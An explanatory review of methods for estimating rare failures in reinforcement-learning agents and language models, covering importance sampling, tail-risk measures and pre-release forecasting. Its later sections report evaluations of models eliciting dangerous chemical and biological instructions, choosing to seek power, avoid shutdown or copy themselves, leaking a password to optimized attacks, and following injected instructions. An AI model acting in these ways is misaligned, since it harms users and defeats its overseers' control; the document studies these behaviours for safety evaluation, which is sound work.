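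This is direct evidence that ordinary testing can hide large differences in the risk of rare failure. It doesn't show that a developer would prefer the riskier checkpoints, because the experiment ranked checkpoints by failure rate instead of mean return. In a short test, mean return would tend to favor the riskier ones only if they also held their heads higher while standing. That would give them an advantage when no failure occurs, like the short route's, but the experiment did not test for one.

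### Do strong agents fail like weak ones?

The method works only if the finished agent has trouble with roughly the same poses as its earlier versions. It does not have to fall as often as they did. If the earlier versions fell 100 times as often from every pose, the predictor would overestimate the risk of each pose by a factor of 100, but it would still rank the poses correctly, and the error would cancel out of the estimated failure rate.

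The two simulations provide good evidence for this assumption. The targeted estimates approached the humanoid's true failure rate, which the researchers had measured in 20 million random episodes. If the predictor had missed a large share of the falls, most estimates would have been too low. The factor-of-three target is lenient, since an estimate that missed half the falls would meet it. But targeted testing also did better under stricter targets.

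The researchers also tried a simpler method. They retested each agent on the exact starting conditions that had led to failures in training. This was often much faster than random testing, taking a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every pose from which it had fallen in training and still fell from others, so the predictor has to generalize beyond the failures seen in training.

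All of these tests used poses from the original collection of 60 million, so they could not show what would happen on a slippery floor or after a shove. Similarly, Metoyer's fresh seeds could not show the effect of an action missing from the original puzzles.

### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Suppose the agent in the numerical example also falls from 1 in 10,000 of the ordinary poses, and the predictor hasn't learned this. The true failure rate is then about 2 in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that the developer sees no falls in the 500 tests of ordinary poses, and the estimate is then typically about half the true rate. In the other 5% of cases, a fall from an ordinary pose has a weight of 1.98 and raises the estimate to roughly ten times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but most developers would think the agent safer than it is, for the same reason most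 investors overrate the crash-prone fund.

The error can be much larger, and the usual checks may not detect it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a case with two kinds of failure. For example, a robot might receive random sideways pushes whose strength follows a normal distribution, and fall if a push is more than four standard deviations to the right or more than three to the left. A tester who knows only about the falls to the right would center the test pushes there.

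The true failure rate is about 1 in 720, but the tester will almost certainly estimate about 1 in 32,000. The estimate is unbiased because a test push strong enough to cause a fall to the left would have a weight of hundreds of millions. But the chance of such a push in any given test is less than 1 in 700 billion. The estimate will therefore settle quickly on the wrong number, and the results will vary so little that it looks precise.

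Uesato and colleagues offer some protection against this. Their humanoid predictor assigns a higher risk to poses unlike any it has seen. A developer can also run random tests alongside the targeted ones, and rely on the random tests if they turn up several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. In the push example, 10,000 random episodes would include about 14 falls and expose the mistake. But if the missed failures happened only once in 110,000 episodes, the random tests would probably miss them too.

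Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a classifier to mark a region that contains every failure, along with some safe cases, and calculate the probability of the whole region. A poor classifier makes the limit looser but does not push it below the true failure rate. This holds only if anything more extreme than a known failure also causes a failure. That is plausible for a push in one direction, but less so for a pose, where bending one joint further might help the robot keep its balance.

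### Searching for more kinds of failure

Developers who want to repair an agent need to find different failures, and a search that always tests the riskiest case may keep finding the same one. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) therefore looks for test settings that are likely to cause a failure and different from one another. *DreamTest* (2026) uses the training records to build a world model, a learned simulation of how an episode will unfold, and picks tests by the outcomes the model predicts. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) adapts its predictor to the agent under test and reports finding failures more efficiently than methods with conventional predictors.

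Danger can also arise during an episode, for example when a walking robot steps on uneven ground. The tester then has to choose a disturbance at each step and multiply the weights of all the steps. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a method in which the choice depends on the system's current state. In four test systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from random testing and earlier forms of importance sampling.

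Some researchers use the same kind of predictor to improve the agent. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), from the robot maker ANYbotics, warn that rare but serious failures can persist in walking robots even when average performance is high. They use a predictor to find terrain where a robot is likely to have trouble, then train it more on that terrain.

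In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a second controller on risky terrain for a simulated four-legged robot, which switches to it whenever the predicted risk is high. After six rounds of training, the robot's failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 episodes. They estimated these rates from about 120,000 weighted tests per version. Training on random terrain lowered the rate only to 3.57, but the two methods also used different training settings and numbers of rounds.

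The repairs created new failures. In matched tests, the new system succeeded in 681 cases where the old one had failed, and failed in 335 where the old one had succeeded. Retesting only the old failures would have missed all 335. The tests deliberately included more risky terrain than usual, so these counts do not show how often each change would happen in ordinary use.

The predictor also chose the terrain for training and for the final tests. He and colleagues present this as convenient because they didn't need a separate predictor for evaluation. But if the predictor underestimates the risk of some type of terrain, the robot gets too little practice there, doesn't switch controllers when it should, and faces too few tests that could reveal the problem.

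Their system lowered the estimated failure rate from 11.2% to 3.7% on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They ran only 50 trials, with weights so uneven that the effective sample size was about 12. The 95% interval for the new system was 1.3% to 6.6%, which doesn't account for errors in the predictor.

### Making a language model worse on purpose

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models. Uesato and colleagues learned from earlier, weaker versions of an agent, whereas Yang and colleagues deliberately create a worse version. They change a copy of the model so that it produces the rare event more often, sample outputs from the copy, and weight each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the copy was.

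A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of an output is the product of the weights of its tokens, and small differences compound quickly. If the copy makes each token of a 200-token output 5% less likely than the original does, that output has a weight of about 28,500. To limit this, the researchers penalize the copy for departing too far from the original and monitor how uneven the weights become.

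They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. When the event was a particular token appearing, with a probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With the smaller of their two models and events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time. Random sampling would need 100 million outputs on average to produce a one-in-100-million event once.

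The comparison with independently measured probabilities is better evidence than checking the weights, which could not have shown whether the copy missed some ways for an event to happen. But the comparison required events simple enough to measure another way, and the largest model had only about 2.6 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the method would work as well for an event such as an agent deleting a company's database.

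Such tests can also be dangerous outside a simulator, because targeted testing greatly reduces the number of episodes but not the number of failures a tester needs to see. In the numerical example, the developer would damage the robot five times whether the five falls took 50,000 random episodes or 1,000 targeted ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, and study forecasts based on near misses instead.

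## Ranking trained policies by their worst episodes

When tests reveal failures, a developer has to decide how heavily to count them against a policy. In safe reinforcement learning research, an agent earns reward for doing its task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behavior. The aim is usually to find the policy with the highest return whose average cost per episode stays within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, examined how such policies behave in their worst episodes. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 25 per episode.

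In their example, a policy has a cost of zero in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, comfortably within the budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. CVaR picks this up because it averages only a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $C$ is the cost of an episode, and $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 test episodes, the estimate is the average of the ten highest episode costs, which is 100 in the example. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if this figure is no higher than the budget. For returns, where low numbers are bad, CVaR averages the lowest outcomes instead, and a higher value is better.

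### Five algorithms and a budget of 25

They first tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, in which a robot must move among hazards. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. The table gives the results for PointGoal1, the only task on which they tested all five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Worst tenth as a multiple of the budget |
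|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |

Across the three tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, and no algorithm was tail-safe. Most algorithms also exceeded the budget on average, so a developer would have rejected them anyway. CPO is the exception, with a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget. But its worst episodes had higher costs than those of the three algorithms with the highest returns, and its return was only about a ninth of theirs. A developer who applied the usual rule would have picked CPO, which accomplished little and was no safer in its worst episodes.

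The worst tenth of CPO's episodes produced about 73% of its total cost. These episodes were all in the test data, but the mean gave them too little weight. A different criterion can fix that.

### Where a tighter constraint worked

Tetteh and Fleming then looked for a way to bring the worst tenth within the budget without losing the return. They tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1:

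- One predicted which situations could still end safely and put safety ahead of reward in the others.
- One told the agent how much of its budget was left and replaced its reward with a penalty once it had overspent.
- One raised the penalty for cost according to the most recent training episodes, in most versions by their worst-case average.
- One predicted a whole range of future costs for each action and penalized the high end of that range.

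None of the measured settings reached the budget. As the penalty grew, the return fell toward zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose.

Results were much better on locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot has to run and each step above a speed limit adds one point of cost. Tetteh and Fleming adapted an earlier method into OQ-SAC, which penalizes high predicted costs and steers exploration toward actions that might turn out well. It was tail-safe with every seed on three of four locomotion tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, it earned a return of 2,868 with no cost in testing. PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,146, but the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 581.

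Methods other than OQ-SAC also produced tail-safe policies. A version that penalized only the average predicted cost was tail-safe on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. So were some older algorithms when the researchers lowered the cost target during training from 25 to 10 or 5, though they tested this with a single seed. The worst-tenth criterion was therefore useful for judging these policies even when training did not use it.

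Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that a policy can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A robot can run well just below a speed limit, and on the Walker2d task one OQ-SAC policy stayed within budget in 99.5% of episodes and earned a high return in most of them. On one navigation task, by contrast, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

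However, a high share of safe episodes does not guarantee a low cost in the worst ones. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth had an average cost of 116. The six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177. The explanation is also tentative because every task on which some method succeeded was a locomotion task, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

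### Bad training runs and bad episodes

Developers can apply CVaR to training runs as well as to episodes. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring both. The robot that can take a short route past a trap shows the difference. Suppose one algorithm always produces robots that take the short route and fall in 1% of episodes. In 99 of 100 training runs, a second algorithm produces a robot that never falls, and in the remaining run it produces one that falls in every episode. Across all runs, 1% of episodes end in a fall with either algorithm.

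With the first algorithm, every run produces a robot with the same true mean return of 69.1, but the worst tenth of each robot's episodes average −119. Comparing runs doesn't expose this problem. With the second algorithm, the worst tenth of the runs average −119, which is far easier to deal with because a developer who tests each robot once will find the bad ones.

Chan and colleagues also measured how far performance drops below its earlier peak during training, again averaging the worst cases. They measured ordinary variation with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They compared five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but did relatively badly on both reliability measures for finished policies. Among four algorithms that play Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better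 median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

A couple of such reversals show that ranking policies by median performance can give a different order from ranking them by reliability, but they don't establish that high scores usually go with poor reliability. Chan and colleagues ran each robot policy 30 times after training, so a disaster with a 1% chance per run would have had a 74% chance of never appearing. Their comparison therefore mainly concerns ordinary bad episodes.

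Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used these measures in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* to evaluate agents that defend simulated computer networks. They say earlier work in the field reported only the mean reward and its variance. They trained 25 agents for each setting, tested each in 1,000 episodes and examined the worst 5%.

Bates and colleagues also changed the score. The usual simulators count the compromised machines at the end of each time step. If an attacker takes over a third machine and the defender recovers it within the same step, the simulator counts only two. They instead counted the highest number compromised at any point in the step. By this count, agents with simple, well-aimed rewards, such as a point for each step with no compromised machine, were more effective and had less severe worst cases than agents with elaborate scoring rules. A CVaR based on the usual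 score would have left out break-ins reversed within a step, however many episodes the researchers ran.

### The worst case, a pass mark and a shortlist

A developer can also compare policies by their single worst observed result, as the TD7 algorithm does with checkpoints. This is simple and strict, but it ignores how often the bad result occurs. The Risky strategy earns 1.5 in most periods and loses 100 in 1% of them, while a much safer version loses 100 only once in 10,000 periods. After one loss each, both have a worst result of −100, so a selector using this measure would prefer the steady strategy that always earns 1 to either of them. The true average over the worst 5% of periods is −18.8 for Risky and about 1.3 for the safer version, so a selector using that average would reject Risky and accept the safer version. The worst observed result also tends to get worse as testing continues,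 so the comparison is fair only between policies with equally long records.

Tetteh and Fleming used CVaR to decide whether a method passed a task. Its worst tenth of episodes had to stay within the budget for every seed, and among the methods that passed, they marked the one with the highest return. Developers then don't have to decide how to weigh return against safety, but a small difference near the limit can determine whether a method passes. On Walker2d, OQ-SAC had the highest return, 1,617, and its worst tenth averaged 10.7 across five seeds, but it failed because one seed reached 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian passed with a return of 1,273, but it only had to pass on three seeds. If a method has an 80% chance of passing on each seed, it has a 51% chance of passing on all three seeds and a 33% chance of passing on all five.

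Sometimes nobody can test all the candidates. A company may have only the logs of the policy it already uses. From those logs it estimates how well each new policy would do, which researchers call off-policy evaluation, and then tries the most promising few on real customers. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a way to judge the estimation method by the $k$ policies it puts on the shortlist:

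$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{true value of the best policy on the shortlist} - \text{value of the current policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist}}.$$

If the current policy is worth 6, a shortlist of policies worth 10, 9 and 8 has a ratio of 4.9, while a shortlist worth 10, 5 and 0 has a ratio of only 1.0. Both lists contain the same best policy, but the company would lose money while trying the rest of the second list. Kiyohara and colleagues compared estimation methods on seven control tasks with ten seeds each. In 36 of the 70 trials, a different method scored best on their ratio than on a common measure of how accurately the estimates rank the policies.

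This ratio measures a different risk from the one CVaR measures. Its denominator is the spread between the policies' averages, so two policies with the same true average count equally even if one fails disastrously once in 100 episodes. It also requires the true values, which researchers know in a simulation but the company doesn't.

### What CVaR misses in a clean record

If a selector knows Risky's true odds, CVaR at 5% works well. The worst 5% of periods consist of the 1% that bring a loss of 100 and another 4% that bring an ordinary gain of 1.5:

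$$\frac{0.01 \times (-100) + 0.04 \times 1.5}{0.05} = -18.8.$$

The steady strategy scores 1, so the selector rejects Risky. But 82% of 20-period records contain no loss. In these records, the worst 5% is a single period with a gain of 1.5, so the selector chooses Risky. The manipulation-proof measure and the worst observed result fail on these records for the same reason.

CVaR improves the choice once the record is long enough to contain a loss or two. The table shows how often a selector wrongly picks Risky.

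| Periods observed | Choosing by the mean | Choosing by the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 204 | 39% | 13% |
| 407 | 23% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3% | under 0.01% |

Under CVaR at 5%, a single loss puts Risky behind in any record shorter than about 4,000 periods, compared with 203 under the mean. The advantage is larger still with 50 candidates of each type, where CVaR cuts the chance that a Risky candidate ranks first after 1,000 periods from about 75% to 0.2%. After 100 periods it would hardly help, because many Risky candidates would not yet have had a loss.

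The pass mark in Safety-Gymnasium can also miss rare, large costs. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes and none in the rest has a true average cost of 100 over its worst tenth of episodes, four times the budget. It has a 37% chance of showing no cost in 100 test episodes, in which case it would pass.

### Sampling the states that affect the tail

With a simulator that can restart from any state, a developer can get more information from the same amount of testing. Most steps of most episodes reveal little about the worst outcomes. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, worked out where to spend the samples instead. Their method has four steps:

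1. The evaluator takes a few samples of what happens next from every combination of state and action, and builds a rough model of the whole task.
2. From this model, the evaluator calculates how much each sample would move the estimated CVaR. For combination $g$, the standard deviation of this effect is $\sigma_g$.
3. The evaluator divides most of the remaining budget in proportion to $\sigma_g$, and spreads a small part evenly in case the first samples were misleading.
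4. The evaluator estimates CVaR from the new samples only.

If one combination has three times the $\sigma_g$ of another, it gets about three-quarters of the samples under the ideal split, which has a squared error only 20% lower than an even split. The saving is larger when few combinations affect the tail. If just one in ten does, the ideal split has a tenth of the squared error of an even split.

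Bourigault and colleagues tested the method on CliffWalking, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff. For the worst 10% of episodes, its squared error was 76% lower than that of running complete episodes with the same total number of steps, and 41% lower than that of sampling states according to how often the agent visits them. The method also beat running complete episodes in all 18 versions of an inventory problem with occasional supply disruptions.

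The first samples have to include the rare outcome, though. If a robot slips into a trap on 1% of its attempts at a step and the evaluator starts with 20 attempts, there is an 82% chance of seeing no slip. If none occurs, the step looks harmless and the evaluator rarely samples it again. The search for the humanoid's failures avoided this problem by using data from earlier versions of the agent that fell more often.

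Bourigault and colleagues ran into the problem when language models repeatedly reviewed their own answers to exam questions. In workflows of six calls, the basic method's squared error was 38% higher than even sampling's for one model and 77% higher for another. The researchers then averaged the method's allocation with one based on how often the workflow reaches each state. Across the six models they tested, the combined allocation had only 6% to 9% of even sampling's error. It still fails if a state is both rarely visited and looks harmless in the first samples.

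These experiments used recorded distributions of the models' answers, so the researchers knew the correct CVaR and could easily repeat the test. Nobody can restart a hedge fund from an arbitrary day, and it is hard to reset a physical robot to the moment before a fall, so the method is mainly useful for simulators and for software whose state a tester can reconstruct.

### Extrapolating from the largest losses

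Another approach uses large but not extreme losses to estimate the extreme ones. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, wanted to train policies to do well in the worst 0.2% of cases. The usual estimate would use only four of every 2,000 simulated results. They used the peaks-over-threshold method instead, which fits a curve to all losses above some threshold $u$ and extends it to larger losses.

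The method relies on a theorem about large losses. For many kinds of distribution, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. It has a scale $\sigma$, which sets the typical size of the excess, and a shape $\xi$, which sets how slowly very large losses become rarer. If $s$ is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the worst fraction of interest, the estimate is

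$$\text{CVaR} \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right).$$

Suppose that 200 of 2,000 losses exceed 10, and the fitted scale is 4 and the shape 0.25. For the worst 0.2%, $s$ is 0.1/0.002 = 50, and the formula gives about 51. The estimate uses 200 losses instead of only the worst four, but it is sensitive to the shape. If the shape were 0.35 with the same scale, the estimate would be about 68.

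The threshold also matters, because ordinary results distort the fit if it is too low and few losses remain if it is too high. Davar and colleagues use a program that tries 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile, and chooses one with a statistical test of fit. If no threshold passes, the program averages the worst observed results instead. The fitted shape parameter must also be below 1, because otherwise the average loss in the tail is infinite.

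In the first experiment, the simulated losses followed the generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which is the best possible case for the method. The method found the right policy faster than the usual estimate did, and its advantage was larger when extreme losses were more common. In the second experiment, a bank had sold an option and had to decide how much of one part of its risk to hedge to limit losses in the worst 0.1% of outcomes. The best of several candidate answers, each tested with a million simulations, was about 60%. With only 1,000 simulations per training step, the usual estimate depended on a single outcome, and the new method came much closer to the right answer, though neither reached it even with 10,000 simulations per step.

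That version could adjust only a few settings of a policy at a time. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended it to neural networks. They trained two networks to hedge an option on a share whose price occasionally jumps. One minimized the usual estimate of the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, and the other minimized the extrapolated estimate.

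| Hedging loss | Usual estimate | Extrapolated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary test, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme market moves only, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme market moves only, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The extreme test contained only price paths with option payoffs in the top 0.1%. A saving of 7.46 on one path in a thousand changes the mean over all paths by less than 0.01, which is too little to notice. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that their result does not show an equally large reduction in overall risk. Their proof that the estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes that losses above the threshold follow the fitted distribution exactly, and passing a test of fit does not establish that.

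The simulated market also included the jumps that cause the extreme losses. At the simulated jump rate, about 2.5% of price paths contain a jump, so even the smallest training set of 50,000 paths would have had more than 1,000 paths with a jump. The method could learn about very large jumps from smaller ones.

Extrapolation works only when the disaster is a larger version of something already in the data. It would fail on a crash-free record of the crash-prone fund, which loses half its money in one month out of 100. A fit to the fund's ordinary months would put the average of the worst 0.5% of months at roughly −2%, when the true figure is −50%. The worst ordinary months contain no information about the crash because it has a different cause.

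### Choosing the fraction

Anyone who uses CVaR has to decide what fraction of episodes, taken from the worst, to average. The table shows how this choice affects the scores of Risky and the version of it that loses 40 instead of 100. The steady strategy scores 1 in every row.

| Worst fraction | Risky, losing 100 | Version losing 40 | Periods needed for ten in the worst fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
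| 1% | −100 | −40 | 1,000 |
| 5% | −18.8 | −6.8 | 200 |
| 10% | −8.65 | −2.65 | 100 |
| 50% | −0.53 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 100% (the mean) | 0.485 | 1.085 | 10 |

The version that loses 40 has a higher true mean than the steady strategy, but a selector who looks at less than the worst 83% of episodes will reject it. Rejecting it lowers the average return by 0.085 a period, which is worthwhile if a loss of 40 would put the selector out of business. An organization that runs thousands of independent copies and can absorb the losses would do better to rank by the mean.

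A larger fraction requires less data, but it can leave CVaR with little to add. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if a policy falls short of its best possible return $x^*$ less often than the chosen fraction $\alpha$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\text{mean} - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}.$$

Two policies with the same best return then rank in the same order by CVaR as by mean. This happened in their tests on questions about financial reports, where the language models' error rates were mostly below the chosen 10%. Samples aimed at the mean worked at least as well there as samples aimed at the tail. CVaR still helps when the riskier policy has a higher best return, as Risky does, because averaging only the worst cases removes most of the extra return that policy earns in good times.

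Averaging a smaller fraction of the worst episodes focuses the score on disasters but requires far more testing. In Safety-Gymnasium, the worst 10% of 100 episodes gave ten episodes to average. The worst 1% would have been the single worst episode, and getting ten would have taken 1,000 episodes per seed.

How often a policy will run helps in choosing how to measure its worst episodes. A delivery robot that makes 1,000 trips a day will have a one-in-1,000 failure about once a day, and an average over the worst 10% of those trips combines that failure with 99 trips that went better. If even one such failure is intolerable, the developer needs to know how often it happens, which that average doesn't show.

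## Forecasting rare failures of language models before release

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the hundreds or thousands of queries in a typical safety test with the billions that language models answer every day after release. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one query in a million. A test of 5,000 queries would have a 99.5% chance of producing no such answer, but a billion queries after release would produce about a thousand. By the 3/p rule, a developer would have to test about three million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

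OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's new model resisted 99.79% of attacks in which outside text contained malicious instructions. At that rate, about 2,100 out of a million such attacks would still succeed.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, devised a way to forecast a language model's failures from a small test in which none occurs. This is possible because a language model picks its words at random, according to probabilities that its developer can calculate or estimate. If a model refuses a dangerous request but had a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it, the developer can measure that chance. The crash-prone fund's losses could not be forecast this way, because its quiet months contain no information about its crashes.

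### From near misses to a forecast

The developer first finds each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. If the behavior is writing one particular sentence, the developer can compute this chance directly from the model's word probabilities. For a broader behavior, such as giving any useful instructions for making a poison, the developer has to sample many answers to the query and count how many show the behavior.

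Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and can take any value, so a forecast made on this scale always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Setting that share to $1/n$ gives a forecast of the score of the riskiest query among $n$:

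$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which also justified extrapolating from large hedging losses to larger ones.

A line on this scale means that if the riskiest query's elicitation probability is written as $10^{-e}$, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $e$ by the same fraction. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the tenth riskiest has one in a million, and the others in the top ten fall on the line between them. The exponent drops from 6 for the tenth riskiest query to 4 for the riskiest, so each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by two-thirds.

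| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 1 in 2.2 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have about one chance in 6,000 of seeing a bad answer. The model would have about a 10% chance of giving at least one bad answer over 100,000 queries, and about a 70% chance over a million. Most of that risk comes from the many moderately risky queries, and the riskiest of the 100,000 contributes less than two percentage points.

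### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. They also tried a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores in the test, so ordinary requests largely determine the forecast for extreme ones.

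The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude. An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

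In 72% of forecasts, the line came within a factor of ten of the riskiest query's true probability. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line also underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

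Those experiments mostly used the probability of a single harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. The average forecast error for the riskiest query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

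Another test measured how likely a model was to choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere under different standing instructions from a business. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the normal curve. The cases that matter most for a forecast are those where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. There the errors were larger but closer together, at 14 points for the line and 18 for the normal curve. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, so its choices may not match what it would do with real tools.

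One experiment used the forecasts to predict whether a cheap model or an expensive one would write the most effective attack on the same budget. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the better option. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time. They can therefore separate candidates with very different risks, but they don't help much when the risks are similar.

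The experiments extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and small errors grow as the factor increases. In the worked example, if the riskiest test query had a probability of one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, and the line changed to match, the forecast for a million queries would be about one in 70 instead of one in 15.

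### Kinds of query that the test lacks

The forecast assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones, and that the line through the highest test scores continues to deployment scale. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts put the highest risk among the other 2,050 about 60 times too low.

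The forecast's error has three parts. The first comes from chance in which scores are in the test, and with ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high. The second arises if the true tail curves away from the line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The third comes from a rare kind of query that is missing from the test, and it is the most dangerous because it always makes the forecast too low.

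Suppose that, in the worked example, one query in 10,000 contains an unusual trick that produces a bad answer half the time. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test queries contains the trick. In that case, the developer has only ordinary queries to go on, which contain no evidence of the trick, and forecasts a 10% chance of any bad answer among 100,000 queries. But about ten of those 100,000 queries would contain the trick, and about five would get bad answers.

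The source of the queries can also change after the test. People who want to misuse a model adapt their requests to its answers, and new users bring new kinds of work. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can look almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once there are enough queries.

### Training the model to fit the forecast

When scores on common queries are poor predictors of scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the language model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the highest scores in the large group, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. The rare, dangerous queries must be in the training set but not necessarily in a later test.

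Training a model only for forecast accuracy can make it more dangerous, because a forecast that is too low becomes accurate if the model fails more often. In an early version, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by ignoring any adjustment that would raise a query's score.

The first experiment with the method used a password game. The developer tells a small language model never to reveal a password, and users try to extract it. Computer-optimized attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, while the 891 later prompts usually contain some. The other experiment used a gridworld, in which an agent must reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, but 1,920 later layouts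 include about three on average.

The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts. Correcting the forecast means adjusting it by its errors on the training sets.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, same model | under 6 | 6 |
| Training directly against the risk | under 6 | 15 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 | 14 |
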